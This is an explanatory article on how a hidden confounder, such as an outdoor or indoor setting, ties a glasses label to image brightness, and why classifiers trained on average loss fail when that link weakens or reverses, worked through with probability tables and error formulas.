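# Hidden confounders that link a label to image brightness, and why pooled classifiers fail when the link reverses

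## How a shared cause links a label to image brightness

Image classification means assigning a label to a picture based on its pixels. The label may name an object, such as an elephant or a horse, or answer a question about the scene. The running example here is whether the person in a photograph wears glasses. Engineers generally collect thousands of photographs labeled with the right answer rather than writing rules by hand. A training procedure then adjusts a model, usually a neural network, until its answers agree with those labels.

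The engineers then test the model on photographs it was not trained on. A good training score reliably predicts the score on this second set only if both sets come from the same probability distribution, which means that each combination of face, glasses, lighting and background is equally likely to appear in either. Often the distributions differ. For example, a company may train the model on holiday snapshots and then run it on pictures from an office camera. This mismatch between the training data and the data the model is used on is usually called domain shift, the term used in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (Jiang and Veitch, 2022).

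Domain shift is especially harmful when the training photographs contain a useful pattern that later photographs lack. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen describe such a pattern in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* (2017; final version in *Machine Learning*, 2021). In their example, a photograph's brightness helps predict whether the person wears glasses. They also simulated this pattern by brightening and darkening photographs of faces.

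### Outdoors and indoors

Suppose some of the training photographs were taken outdoors and the rest indoors. Outdoors, people tend to wear sunglasses, and daylight makes the picture bright. Indoors, fewer people wear glasses and the picture is darker. The setting, D, is a confounder, which is a variable that influences two others and so makes them vary together. It is hidden because nobody recorded it.

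An invented example illustrates how strong the resulting link can be. In it, half of the photographs are taken outdoors. The probability of glasses is 0.8 outdoors and 0.2 indoors, and the probability of a bright picture is 0.9 outdoors and 0.1 indoors. Within each setting, glasses and brightness are independent, so their probabilities multiply.

| | Glasses, bright | Glasses, dark | No glasses, bright | No glasses, dark |
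|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |
| Indoors | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| All photographs (average of the two rows) | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

In the whole collection, P(glasses and bright) is 0.37. Half of all photographs show glasses and half are bright, so this probability would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if the two were unrelated. Dividing 0.37 by 0.50, the share of photographs that are bright, gives P(glasses | bright) = 0.74, where the vertical bar means "among those that are". Among dark photographs, the share with glasses is 0.26. Someone who judged by brightness alone, answering "glasses" for every bright photograph and "no glasses" for every dark one, would be right 74% of the time.

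Yet brightness and glasses do not affect each other in this set-up. The 0.74 comes entirely through D, the setting. A bright picture comes from outdoors with probability 0.9, and people outdoors wear glasses with probability 0.8. It comes from indoors with probability 0.1, and people there wear glasses with probability 0.2. The probability that someone in a bright picture wears glasses is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Once the setting is known, brightness gives no further information about glasses. Outdoors, the share of people wearing glasses is 0.72/0.90 = 0.8 in bright pictures and 0.08/0.10 = 0.8 in dark ones.

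The link between glasses and brightness is also weaker than either influence that produces it. Going outdoors raises the probability of glasses by 0.6 and the probability of a bright picture by 0.8. The probability of glasses is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 higher in bright pictures than in dark ones.

Researchers usually call such a link a spurious correlation, and some define the term by probabilities alone. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, counts an attribute and a label as spuriously correlated when the probability of the label given the attribute differs from its overall probability, whether or not anyone has observed the attribute. Brightness meets this definition because the label's probability is 0.74 given brightness and 0.50 overall. A visible spectacle frame would also meet it, even though a glasses detector should use the frame. Telling a spurious association from a useful one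 therefore requires some account of what causes what.

### The causal graph and its equations

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. In the glasses task, D has arrows to the label Y (glasses or no glasses) and to the brightness of the image, but there is no arrow between Y and brightness. Y has an arrow to the part of the image that shows the glasses. That part and the brightness both have arrows to X, the finished image.

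The same structure can take the form of equations, one for each quantity. Adapted to this task from Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, they are:

```
Y        ←  k_Y(D, ε_Y)
X_core   ←  k_core(Y, ID)
X_style  ←  k_style(ε_style) + Δ      (D influences Δ)
X        ←  k_image(X_core, X_style)
```

The arrow "←" means that the quantity on the left takes its value from those on the right. Each k is a function, possibly a very complicated one, and each ε is a chance influence independent of the others. ID is the person's identity, which matters because glasses and faces look different from person to person. X_core is the appearance of the glasses or of the bare face, and X_style is the brightness. The setting affects the picture through Δ, a shift in brightness.

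The original equations also let style depend on Y and ID. This would cover, for example, a person who always poses by a window, or dark lenses that slightly lower the average brightness of a face. The version above leaves out those influences so that the whole link between glasses and brightness comes from D, as it does in the table.

The same structure can arise with image features other than brightness. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen draw the graph for the task of telling adults from children in pictures of stick figures, and they describe the brightness example as having the same structure. In the stick-figure task, D is the place of observation, the core feature is height, and the style feature is movement. A place where children play yields pictures of small, lively figures, while adults elsewhere stand still. *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* (2023) uses the task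 of recognising handwritten digits in artificial colours, where confounders link the digit's shape to the foreground and background colours.

*Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* (2020) argues by elimination that the link comes from a common cause, using photographs in which a hand tends to appear with a ladle. The hand in the picture does not make the object a ladle, so if the correlation is not due to chance or to a common effect of the two, some confounder must cause both. A common effect can create a correlation without a shared cause. For example, if a website accepted only photographs that were bright or showed glasses, every dark picture on the site would show glasses, and brightness and glasses would be negatively correlated. The paper's argument and the equations above both assume there is no such selection.

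### Seeing brightness and setting it

The equations also let us define an intervention precisely, as a change to one quantity, made from outside, that leaves the other equations as they are. A brightness intervention deliberately changes an image's brightness and leaves the rest of the scene as it was, as when someone moves the brightness slider in photo-editing software.

If we use the slider to brighten a random photograph from the collection in the table, the probability that the person wears glasses is still 0.5, because the slider doesn't change whether they wear glasses. For a random photograph that was already bright, the probability is 0.74. This difference between setting the brightness and observing it indicates confounding. *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2021) uses this test to define what it means for a label and a nuisance attribute to be correlated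 but not causally related, which is that intervening on either one leaves the distribution of the other unchanged. The paper adds that such a correlation often arises through an unobserved third variable, such as the environment where the data came from.

Moving the photographer from the living room to the beach is a different act. That changes D, and glasses and brightness change with it.

### Predicting a cause from its effect

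A classifier predicts the label from the image, but the arrows in the graph run from the label to the image. Prediction against the direction of the arrows is called anticausal. *Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models* (2011) gives the example of a handwritten digit. A person intends to write a 7, and this intention causes the hand movements that leave an image of a 7 on the paper. A program that reads the digit infers the intention from the image. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf say in *Generalization in anti-causal learning* (2018) that most machine-learning tasks have this form.

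In the glasses example, Y can stand for whether the person in front of the camera is actually wearing glasses, which makes Y a cause of the image. Glasses on a face change the pixels, but painting frames onto a photograph does not put glasses on the person. Y can also stand for the label in the dataset, which often comes from someone who looked at the picture, and in that case the image is a cause of Y. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen discuss both readings in a footnote, and the first suits the present question better.

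The direction matters because it rules out predicting the label only from its own causes. Such predictions might survive changes elsewhere if causal relations stay the same across domains. Jiang and Veitch call this strategy tempting but note that many real problems are anticausal. In the glasses task, the only cause of Y in the graph is D, which is not among the inputs. Every pixel is downstream of the label, D, or both.

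*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) examined how the direction of prediction affects what is easy or hard to learn, in the simplest case of one cause and one effect with no unobserved confounders. Adding D opens a second route from the image to the label. The classifier can still infer the glasses from the look of the frames, which the glasses produce, but it can also infer the setting from the brightness and then predict what people in that setting usually wear. Both routes carry information about the training photographs, but the second holds only as long as settings, lighting and habits are related as they were when the data was collected.

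An engineer can estimate brightness from any image, but D, at the other end of that second route, is hidden because the dataset has no column for it. A person might guess D from a strip of sky in the background, but without a record of it nobody can readily sort the photographs by setting and check the model on each group. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's networks take in a face photograph as 64 by 48 pixels with three colour values each, 9,216 numbers in all. The average of those numbers is a serviceable measure of brightness, though a white shirt raises it as well as the sun does.

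### Core features, style features and shortcuts

The subscripts in the equations distinguish two kinds of image feature. The distribution of a core feature, given the label, stays the same between training and test data, while that of a style feature can change. In this example, the shape of spectacle frames is a core feature and brightness is a style feature. *Guarding Against Adversarial Domain Shifts with Counterfactual Regularization* (2017), the first version of Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's paper, also calls the two kinds "immutable" and "mutable", and lists hair colour and posture among a person's mutable features.

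These definitions include the words "given the label", so a change in how common a label is does not stop a feature from being core. If the test photographs contain twice as many glasses-wearers as the training photographs, frames will appear twice as often, but their shape is still a core feature because the frames look the same among people with glasses. Brightness is a style feature because its distribution can change even among people with glasses, for instance when the new photographs show them at their desks.

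In the outdoor example, people with glasses wear sunglasses outdoors and mostly clear lenses indoors, so the look of their lenses depends partly on the setting. But in the equations, X_core depends only on the label and the person. Dark lenses are therefore a style feature, and the core feature has to be something that sunglasses and reading glasses share, such as the frame.

Which features count as core also depends on the task. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen ask whether grey is an integral part of being an elephant. They take the question from *Elmer*, a children's book about a patchwork elephant, in which a single colourful animal is enough to show the reader that elephants need not be grey. Grey may be a dependable sign for a program that counts elephants in wildlife photographs, but it is a matter of style for one that must also recognise elephants in picture books. Similarly, glasses are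 the label in the running task, but they are the style feature in another of the paper's experiments, where the task is to tell men from women. Which features are core cannot be calculated from the pixels of one training set, because it depends on how later images will differ and on what the label is supposed to mean.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Some style features are not shortcuts. If photographs were tilted at random, regardless of who wore glasses, tilt would be a style feature but would not help predict the label. Brightness becomes a shortcut because D ties it to the label. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) uses the term shortcut learning for cases where a deep network learns to rely on rules that are easy to pick up but "non-causal", and that stop working once the data change. The word "non-causal" needs some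 care in an anticausal task, because the frames do not cause the label either. They differ from brightness because they are an effect of the label.

### The pooled classifier

The standard way to train a classifier makes no use of any of these distinctions. It looks for the parameters θ (the adjustable numbers inside the network) that solve

```
minimise over θ:   (1/n) · Σ ℓ(y_i, f_θ(x_i))  +  γ · pen(θ)
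```

Here n is the number of training photographs, x_i is the i-th photograph, y_i is its label, and f_θ(x_i) is the model's prediction. The loss ℓ grows as the prediction gets worse. The last term, with weight γ, discourages needlessly complicated models, typically by keeping the squares of the parameters small. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen call the result the pooled estimator because it combines all the examples. A pooled classifier is one trained to minimise average loss over all examples, ignoring which of them show the same person or come from the same setting. Two photographs of one woman in her glasses, one taken in a garden and the other in a kitchen, enter the sum as if they were unrelated.

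*UNMASK* notes that a trained classifier may rely on only some of the attributes that correlate with its label. Average loss is a poor way to find out which ones. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a paper on AI agents that pick the wrong software tool because of an irrelevant cue, points out that average loss can be low even when a model relies on a shortcut. The paper therefore divides the examples into groups, one for each combination of label and attribute, and compares the worst group with the average.

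The last row of the table has four such groups. A crude rule that labels every bright picture "glasses" and every dark one "no glasses" has an error rate of 0.13 + 0.13 = 26% over the whole collection. It makes no mistakes on people with glasses in bright pictures or people without glasses in dark ones, but it misclassifies every photograph in the other two groups.

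## What must change for the link to weaken or reverse

A classifier that relies on brightness to detect glasses fails more often when new photographs include more dark pictures with glasses and bright pictures without them. How common these pictures are depends on why they were scarce in the training data. A shared setting could explain the scarcity, but other explanations fit the same numbers and would lead us to expect different failure rates.

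### Three sources of the same association

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways a label and an irrelevant attribute can be associated when neither affects the other. One is confounding by a common cause, such as the outdoor setting. The other is selection, where the chance that an example enters the dataset depends on both the label and the attribute. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) lists a third source, a direct effect of the label on the attribute.

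Selection can produce a positive correlation as well as a negative one. Suppose that glasses and brightness are unrelated among all uploaded photographs, and a quarter of the photographs show each combination of the two. An editor keeps only pictures whose label is beyond doubt. Dark pictures with glasses often fail because the frames are hard to see, and bright bare faces often fail because glare could hide a rimless pair. If the editor keeps 35% of the pictures in these two groups and all the others, glasses and brightness become positively correlated in the remaining collection. A filter on image quality alone would not create this correlation, but the editor's filter does because it treats dark pictures differently depending on the label. Medical datasets go through similar filters. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point out that doctors refer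 patients for a biopsy only if a skin examination raises suspicion, so a dataset with biopsy results does not represent skin lesions in general.

A label can also affect the image directly, without a shared setting or a filter. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen cite an analysis by Kuehlkamp and colleagues (2017) of programs that predict a person's gender from images of the iris. Mascara makes eyelashes thicker and darker, and some eyelashes remain in the picture after software isolates the iris. The programs did well on certain datasets, but their accuracy dropped on images of people without cosmetics. The equivalent for brightness would be a photographer who tends to turn up the lamp when the sitter wears glasses, so that 74% of people with glasses and 26% of people without them are in bright pictures.

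In all three invented stories, whether the cause is the outdoor setting, the editor or the lamp, 37% of the photographs are bright and show glasses, 37% are dark and show no glasses, and 13% fall into each of the other two groups. A researcher who has only the labels and brightness values from one of these datasets therefore cannot tell which story is true.

Kaur and colleagues show that statistical tests on data from several known sources can separate the three cases if the researcher has recorded all the relevant attributes and every attribute correlated with the label is of the same type. For example, if the label is independent of the data source once the attribute is known, selection is the likely explanation. But in their more general model, where the core features also vary with the source, the observed data are not enough to tell the cases apart, so someone has to specify which one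 applies. Castro and colleagues likewise advise reconstructing how a dataset was produced before drawing its causal graph.

The three associations break under different conditions. The association created by the editor disappears when the classifier runs on photographs that nobody has filtered. The one created by the photographer lasts as long as the photographer keeps using the lamp in the same way, indoors or outdoors. The one created by the setting depends on which settings the new photographs show and on what people and cameras do in each.

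A training constraint meant to correct the problem can also work less well if it assumes the wrong relationship between label and lighting. Kaur and colleagues tied lighting to object type in small NORB, a collection of photographs of toys, so that the label directly affected the lighting. Accuracy on data from an unseen source was 85.4% when their training constraint matched this structure, and between 72.7% and 79.7% with three constraints that did not.

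### What a new mix of settings can do

When glasses and brightness share a common cause, we can use their covariance to calculate how much the association can change. Let Y be 1 if the person in the picture wears glasses and 0 otherwise, and let B be 1 if the picture is bright and 0 if it is dark. The covariance is E[YB] − E[Y]E[B], where E stands for an average. It is positive if glasses and brightness occur together more often than they would by chance, and negative if they occur together less often.

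Write g(D) = E[Y | D] for the share of people with glasses in setting D, and b(D) = E[B | D] for the share of bright pictures there. Within a setting, glasses and brightness are independent, so E[YB | D] = g(D)·b(D). Averaging over the settings gives

```
Cov(Y, B) = E[g(D)·b(D)] − E[g(D)]·E[b(D)]
          = Cov(E[Y | D], E[B | D])
```

The whole covariance thus comes from differences between settings. With only two settings, and a share p of the photographs from outdoors, it simplifies to

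```
Cov(Y, B) = p(1 − p) · (g_out − g_in) · (b_out − b_in)
```

In the invented indoor–outdoor collection, half the photographs were taken outdoors (p = 0.5) and the two differences are 0.6 and 0.8, so the covariance is 0.25 × 0.48 = 0.12. If 90% were taken outdoors instead, the covariance would fall to 0.09 × 0.48 = 0.043.

| Share of outdoor photographs | Cov(Y, B) | P(glasses given bright) | P(glasses given dark) |
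|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.043 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.043 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Changing the mix of indoor and outdoor photographs can remove the association between glasses and brightness, but it cannot reverse it. The factor p(1 − p) is zero when every photograph comes from the same setting, as with a camera fixed in an office, and brightness then carries no information about glasses. Otherwise p(1 − p) is positive, so the sign of the covariance depends only on the two differences, which describe what happens within each setting.

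In the table, the overall frequency of glasses also changes with the mix. Veitch and colleagues exclude such changes from their definition of a spurious shift, because a new label frequency can alter a classifier's error even without a spurious association. Here the share of people with glasses is 0.2 + 0.6p, so holding it constant also holds p constant, and no change in the mix can meet their definition.

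### Two routes to a reversal

The link can weaken or reverse if the mechanisms change, meaning how the setting affects glasses or brightness. Suppose the new photographs come from a phone that fires its flash indoors and underexposes faces against a bright sky. If the probability of a bright picture becomes 0.1 outdoors and 0.9 indoors, the second difference changes from 0.8 to −0.8, and with equal numbers of indoor and outdoor photographs the covariance becomes −0.12. The link reverses only if exactly one of the two differences changes sign. If people also began to wear glasses mostly indoors, both would change sign and the covariance would be positive again.

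Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen simulated this kind of reversal. They motivate the experiment with a hidden outdoor–indoor variable, but their procedure for altering the images does not use one. In the training set, it brightens each picture that shows glasses by a random amount and darkens each picture that does not. In the reversed test set, it does the opposite. The label therefore affects brightness directly, which is equivalent to having a common cause that always coincides with the label.

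The second route leaves every mechanism as it was but needs more than two settings. With any number of settings, where p_i is the share of photographs from setting i, the covariance is a sum over all pairs:

```
Cov(Y, B) = Σ_{i<j}  p_i · p_j · (g_i − g_j) · (b_i − b_j)
```

Two settings make only one pair, so the total has the same sign as that pair. With three or more settings, some pairs can be positive and others negative, and the shares determine the sign of the total. The four invented settings below show this.

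| Setting | P(glasses) | P(bright) | Share in training | Share in later data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room in the evening | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Beach | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Passport-photo booth | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Dim reading room | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first two rows reproduce the original collection. In the later data, a bright picture comes from the booth with probability 0.9 and from the reading room with probability 0.1. The probability that it shows glasses is therefore 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, down from 0.74. The covariance changes from 0.12 to −0.12. People at the beach still wear sunglasses and booths are just as bright as before, but the photographs now come from different places.

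The association can reverse even when every setting occurs in both the training photographs and the later ones. If the booth and the reading room together supply 5% of the training photographs, in equal parts, P(glasses | bright) is 0.72 in training. If they supply 95% of the later photographs, it is 0.28 there.

*Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) calls this kind of change a latent subgroup shift. The frequencies of unobserved subgroups differ between two datasets, but the distribution of everything else within each subgroup stays the same. The paper's example is a model moved from one hospital to another whose patients differ in social and economic circumstances.

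### Shifts that are easy to confuse with a reversal

Two better-known kinds of shift have standard corrections, but neither correction suits the four-setting example. The first is label shift, in which class frequencies change but P(image | label) stays fixed. Suppose the share of people with glasses in the original collection falls from 50% to 20%, while people with and without glasses look as they did before. P(glasses | bright) drops from 0.74 to 0.42, and P(glasses | dark) drops from 0.26 to 0.08. Glasses are rarer in both bright and dark pictures, but a bright picture is still about five times as likely to show them as a dark one.

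Label shift cannot reverse the association, because the direction depends only on the fraction of each class's pictures that are bright, and label shift holds those fractions fixed. The move from the living room and beach to the booth and reading room changes them instead. Half of the people wear glasses before and after, but P(bright | glasses) falls from 0.74 to 0.26. The usual correction for label shift reweights a model's output by the ratio of new to old class frequencies, which is 1 here, so the correction has no effect.

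Under covariate shift, the distribution of images changes while P(label | image) stays fixed. If brightness were the classifier's only input, the four-setting example would violate this condition, because the probability of glasses in a bright picture falls from 0.74 to 0.26. The usual correction gives more weight to training images of the kinds that are more common in the new data. It would have no effect here, because half of the pictures are bright in both collections. An engineer who monitored only the share of bright pictures and the share of people with glasses would see no change.

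With the whole image as input, it depends on how clearly the glasses show. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues write the error from wrongly assuming covariate shift as

```
P(Y | X) − Q(Y | X) = Σ_u  P(Y | X, u) · [P(u | X) − Q(u | X)]
```

where P refers to the training data, Q to the new data, and u runs over the hidden subgroups. They conclude that this error is non-zero whenever there is a shift, on the assumption that the subgroup affects the label even when the image is known. For a sharp photograph of spectacle frames, that assumption fails. The label is certain in every setting, P(Y | X, u) is the same for every u, and the sum is zero because the bracketed differences cancel. For a small or blurred photograph that leaves some doubt, the setting still matters, and the right answer to "how likely are glasses here?" changes with the mix of settings.

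Unlike these changes, uniform darkening neither weakens nor reverses the link. Suppose pictures with glasses have an average brightness of 120, pictures without them average 80, and a new camera lowers every picture by 40. The averages become 80 and 40. Pictures with glasses are still brighter by 40, and the covariance between the label and measured brightness is unchanged. But a classifier that learned to answer "glasses" above a brightness of 100 would miss most pictures with glasses. Castro and colleagues use the term acquisition shift for changes in the scanner, contrast or imaging protocol, and a darker camera fits that description. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen tested the opposite change by brightening every image in a test set, and their pooled classifier did badly on it as well as on the reversed test set. Poor results after a uniform change therefore indicate that a classifier uses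 brightness, but not that the association has reversed.

| Type of shift | What stays fixed | Can the glasses–brightness association reverse? |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift | P(image given label) | No |
| Covariate shift | P(label given image) | Not if brightness is the only input; possibly if the image also shows the frames |
| Uniform darkening | The scenes, the labels and the order of the pictures by brightness | No |
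| New mix of two settings | Everything within each setting | No, but it can vanish |
| New mix of three or more settings | Everything within each setting | Yes |
| Changed mechanism | Whatever the change does not touch | Yes |

### How realistic a full reversal is

Complete reversals are probably uncommon for brightness. A classifier trained on holiday snapshots is more likely to be applied to office photographs, where the association disappears, than to photographs in which people with glasses are in darker places than people without them. The mascara case fits this expectation, since accuracy dropped on images without cosmetics, where the association was absent but not reversed. Experimenters usually have to construct a reversal. For the task of telling men from women, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen used training photographs in which mostly the men wore glasses, and a test set in which every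 woman wore glasses and no man did.

But reversed tests remain common. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) aims for good performance on test data where the correlation between the label and a spurious attribute is "reduced or inverted". *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a colour that agrees with the label with probability p in training and 1 − p in testing.

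One reason to run such tests is that a classifier that uses frames and one that uses brightness can both score well on a matched test set, in which brightness relates to the label as it did in training. The reversed set separates the two more sharply than a set with no association would, because the brightness cue is wrong more often than it is right in the reversed set.

A reversed result also helps to estimate what happens under milder shifts. Call a picture conflicting if it is dark with glasses or bright without them, and let s be the share of such pictures. A fixed classifier's error is then

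```
error(s) = (1 − s) · e_agree + s · e_conflict
```

where e_agree and e_conflict are its error rates on the two kinds of picture. In the invented example, s is 0.26 in the matched set and 0.74 in the reversed set. Two measurements are enough to solve for both error rates, and the error on a collection with no association (s = 0.5) lies exactly halfway between the two results. This assumes that the pictures within each of the four groups look alike in all the collections, and that the two agreeing groups stay equal in size, as do the two conflicting ones. The reversed error is thus best read as one end of a range rather than as a forecast for an ordinary office camera.

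Some researchers want to know the worst case as a guarantee. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) considers coloured digits whose colour agrees with the label for 90% of the digits in one training source and 80% in another, and lets the mechanism that assigns colours change in the target data. The worst-case risk, meaning the expected loss in the least favourable target, was about 0.95 for ordinary training on average loss and about 0.65 for invariant risk minimisation, a method that looks for patterns that hold across the training sources.

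The harm from a reversed link also depends on the training data. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) uses coloured digits from sources where colour and label are positively related and one source where the relation is reversed. Adding another source with a positive but weaker relation left a wide gap between the methods' worst and median accuracy across sources. The gap was much smaller when the added source had a reversed relation instead, because the training data for the hardest test then included a reversed source.

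## Why the best classifier for the training data fails on reversed data

On new photographs from the same source as the training set, a classifier that uses both brightness and spectacle frames makes fewer mistakes than one that uses only the frames. Minimising average loss therefore favours using both. On reversed data, the classifier that uses both makes more mistakes than the one that uses only the frames. How many more depends on how much evidence brightness gives about the label compared with the frames.

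### How the evidence from frames and brightness adds up

Evidence is easiest to add up as log-odds. The odds of glasses are P(glasses) divided by P(no glasses), so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. They are positive when glasses are more likely than not. Write c for the core feature, here the look of the eye region, and b for brightness. If c and b are independent among people with glasses, and also among people without them, Bayes' rule gives

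```
log [P(Y=1 | c, b) / P(Y=0 | c, b)]
      =  log [P(c | Y=1) / P(c | Y=0)]      (core term)
      +  log [P(b | Y=1) / P(b | Y=0)]      (brightness term)
      +  log [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)]              (label frequency)
```

The last term is zero when half of the pictures show glasses. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proves an equivalent formula for two features that are independent given the label, one with a stable relation to the label and one with an unstable relation.

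If brightness is either "bright" or "dark", its term takes only two values. According to a lemma in *Complexity Matters* (2024), when a cue agrees with the label in a share λ of the examples, the best prediction from that cue alone has log-odds of ±log(λ/(1 − λ)). In the invented indoor–outdoor collection, λ is 0.74, so the term is ±1.05. A bright picture therefore multiplies the odds of glasses by 2.85, and a dark one divides them by the same factor.

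Suppose a blurred photograph shows something that could be a thin frame, and the probability of glasses based on the eye region alone is 0.6, or odds of 1.5. If the picture is dark, the odds fall to 0.53 and the probability to 0.35. The best answer is then "no glasses", which is correct for 65% of such pictures in the training distribution. In the reversed collection, a dark picture raises the odds instead, and the probability of glasses is 0.81, so "no glasses" is wrong about four times out of five.

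The classifier is much less likely to get a sharp photograph wrong. If the frames alone give odds of 1,000 to 1 that the person wears glasses, a dark picture lowers the odds to about 350 to 1, and the answer does not change. The reversal therefore causes errors on photographs where the frames leave enough doubt for brightness to change the answer. The stronger the link between brightness and glasses in training, the more photographs fall into this group.

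The causal graph implies the independence that the formula needs, provided that glasses-wearers who go outdoors look no different around the eyes from those who stay in. This independence does not fully hold in real photographs. For example, frames are harder to see in a dark picture, so how much the eye region reveals about the label depends on brightness. The best classifier would still use brightness, but its log-odds would not split into separate terms.

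### Why more photographs do not help

Answering "glasses" whenever the log-odds are positive gives the lowest possible error rate on the training distribution for a rule based on c and b. The correct probabilities also give the lowest possible average logistic loss, a common loss for such tasks. A sufficiently flexible pooled classifier should therefore approach the sum above, including the brightness term, as its training set grows. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) makes the same point about normally distributed features, where the optimal classifier gives weight to any feature informative about the label, even if the feature's relation to the label varies between environments.

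Relying on brightness improves a classifier's score on new examples from the same distribution as the training data. An overfitted model, by contrast, does badly on those examples because it has fit accidents of its training examples. An engineer who holds back part of the collection to check for overfitting would therefore find nothing wrong.

More training data can only make the estimate of the brightness term more precise. The sampling error in the share of bright pictures is about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 pictures of people with glasses, and about 0.14 points with 100,000. Both estimates centre on 74%, but the share in the reversed collection is 26%.

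Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen studied both situations. In one experiment they trained networks on fewer than 300 photographs of ten people, where people with glasses might have darker backgrounds by chance. They note that such imbalances shrink as the sample grows, but the biases in their other experiments persist however many images there are.

One of those other experiments shows how little extra images can help. The researchers lowered the JPEG quality of pictures with glasses in the training set, and of pictures without glasses in the reversed test set. The pooled network's error was 2% on matched data and 65% on reversed data. They then added copies of 5,000 pictures with glasses, each saved at a slightly different low quality, so low quality still went with glasses. The pooled network did about as badly as before.

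### Error rates with two normally distributed features

The size of the failure depends on how informative brightness is compared with the frames. A model that describes each photograph with two numbers, a core feature C for the frames and brightness B, makes this comparison exact. Let the label Y be +1 for glasses and −1 for no glasses, with both equally common. C has a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean +μ for people with glasses and −μ for people without. B, measured from its overall average, also has variance 1, with means +m and −m. Given the label, C and B are independent.

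The core term in the log-odds is then 2μC and the brightness term is 2mB. The best classifier for the training data answers "glasses" when the score S = μC + mB is positive. In pictures with glasses, S has mean μ² + m² and variance μ² + m². The classifier is wrong when S is negative, which happens with probability

```
Φ( −(μ² + m²) / √(μ² + m²) )  =  Φ( −√(μ² + m²) )
```

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. By symmetry, pictures without glasses have the same error rate.

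On reversed data, the mean of B in pictures with glasses is −m, so the mean of S in those pictures drops to μ² − m² while its variance stays the same. If brightness is unrelated to the label and has mean 0 in pictures with or without glasses, the mean of S in pictures with glasses is μ². A classifier that uses only C has the same error on all three kinds of data.

| Classifier and data | Error rate | With μ = 1.5 and m = 1 |
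|---|---|---|
| Frames and brightness, matched data | Φ(−√(μ² + m²)) | 3.6% |
| Frames and brightness, uninformative brightness | Φ(−μ²/√(μ² + m²)) | 10.6% |
| Frames and brightness, reversed data | Φ(−(μ² − m²)/√(μ² + m²)) | 24.4% |
| Frames alone, any of the three | Φ(−μ) | 6.7% |

Using brightness nearly halves the error on matched data, from 6.7% to 3.6%, but raises it by almost 18 percentage points on reversed data. Even if the link disappears instead of reversing, the classifier does worse than one that uses only the frames, because brightness then adds noise to the score.

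The 10.6% figure assumes that, once the link disappears, every picture's brightness varies around the same average. The link can also disappear because half of the new pictures follow the old pattern and half follow the reversed one. Brightness is then uninformative overall, but the error is 14.0%, the average of 3.6% and 24.4%. The error is higher because brightness varies more in the mixed collection, which increases the noise.

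### How the error depends on the weight given to brightness

A classifier can use brightness only partly. Suppose it predicts "glasses" when C + wB is positive, where w is the weight on brightness relative to the frames. Its error is Φ(−(μ + wm)/√(1 + w²)) on matched data and Φ(−(μ − wm)/√(1 + w²)) on reversed data. The best weight for the training data is w = m/μ, or 0.67 in the example.

| Weight w | Matched data | Uninformative brightness | Reversed data |
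|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 0.2 | 4.8% | 7.1% | 10.1% |
| 0.4 | 3.9% | 8.2% | 15.4% |
| 0.67 | 3.6% | 10.6% | 24.4% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 14.4% | 36.2% |

The last part of the gain on matched data raises the reversed error by far the most for its size. Raising the weight from 0.4 to 0.67 lowers the matched error by only 0.3 points but raises the reversed error by 9 points. A procedure that uses only matched data will still choose the higher weight, because the increase in reversed error can't be measured on that data.

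In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) analyse the same two-feature model and prove that no linear classifier can keep its error below Φ(−μ) on both matched and reversed data. Only a classifier that gives brightness no weight reaches this bound. A positive weight lowers μ − wm and raises the denominator, which increases the reversed error. A negative weight increases the matched error in the same way.

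The reversed error exceeds 50% when m is greater than μ, because the average score then falls on the wrong side of zero. Garg and colleagues use a core strength of 1 and a spurious strength of 2 to imitate Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background usually indicates the type of bird. With these values, the classifier that is best on matched data has an error of 1.3% on that data and, according to the formula, 91% on reversed data.

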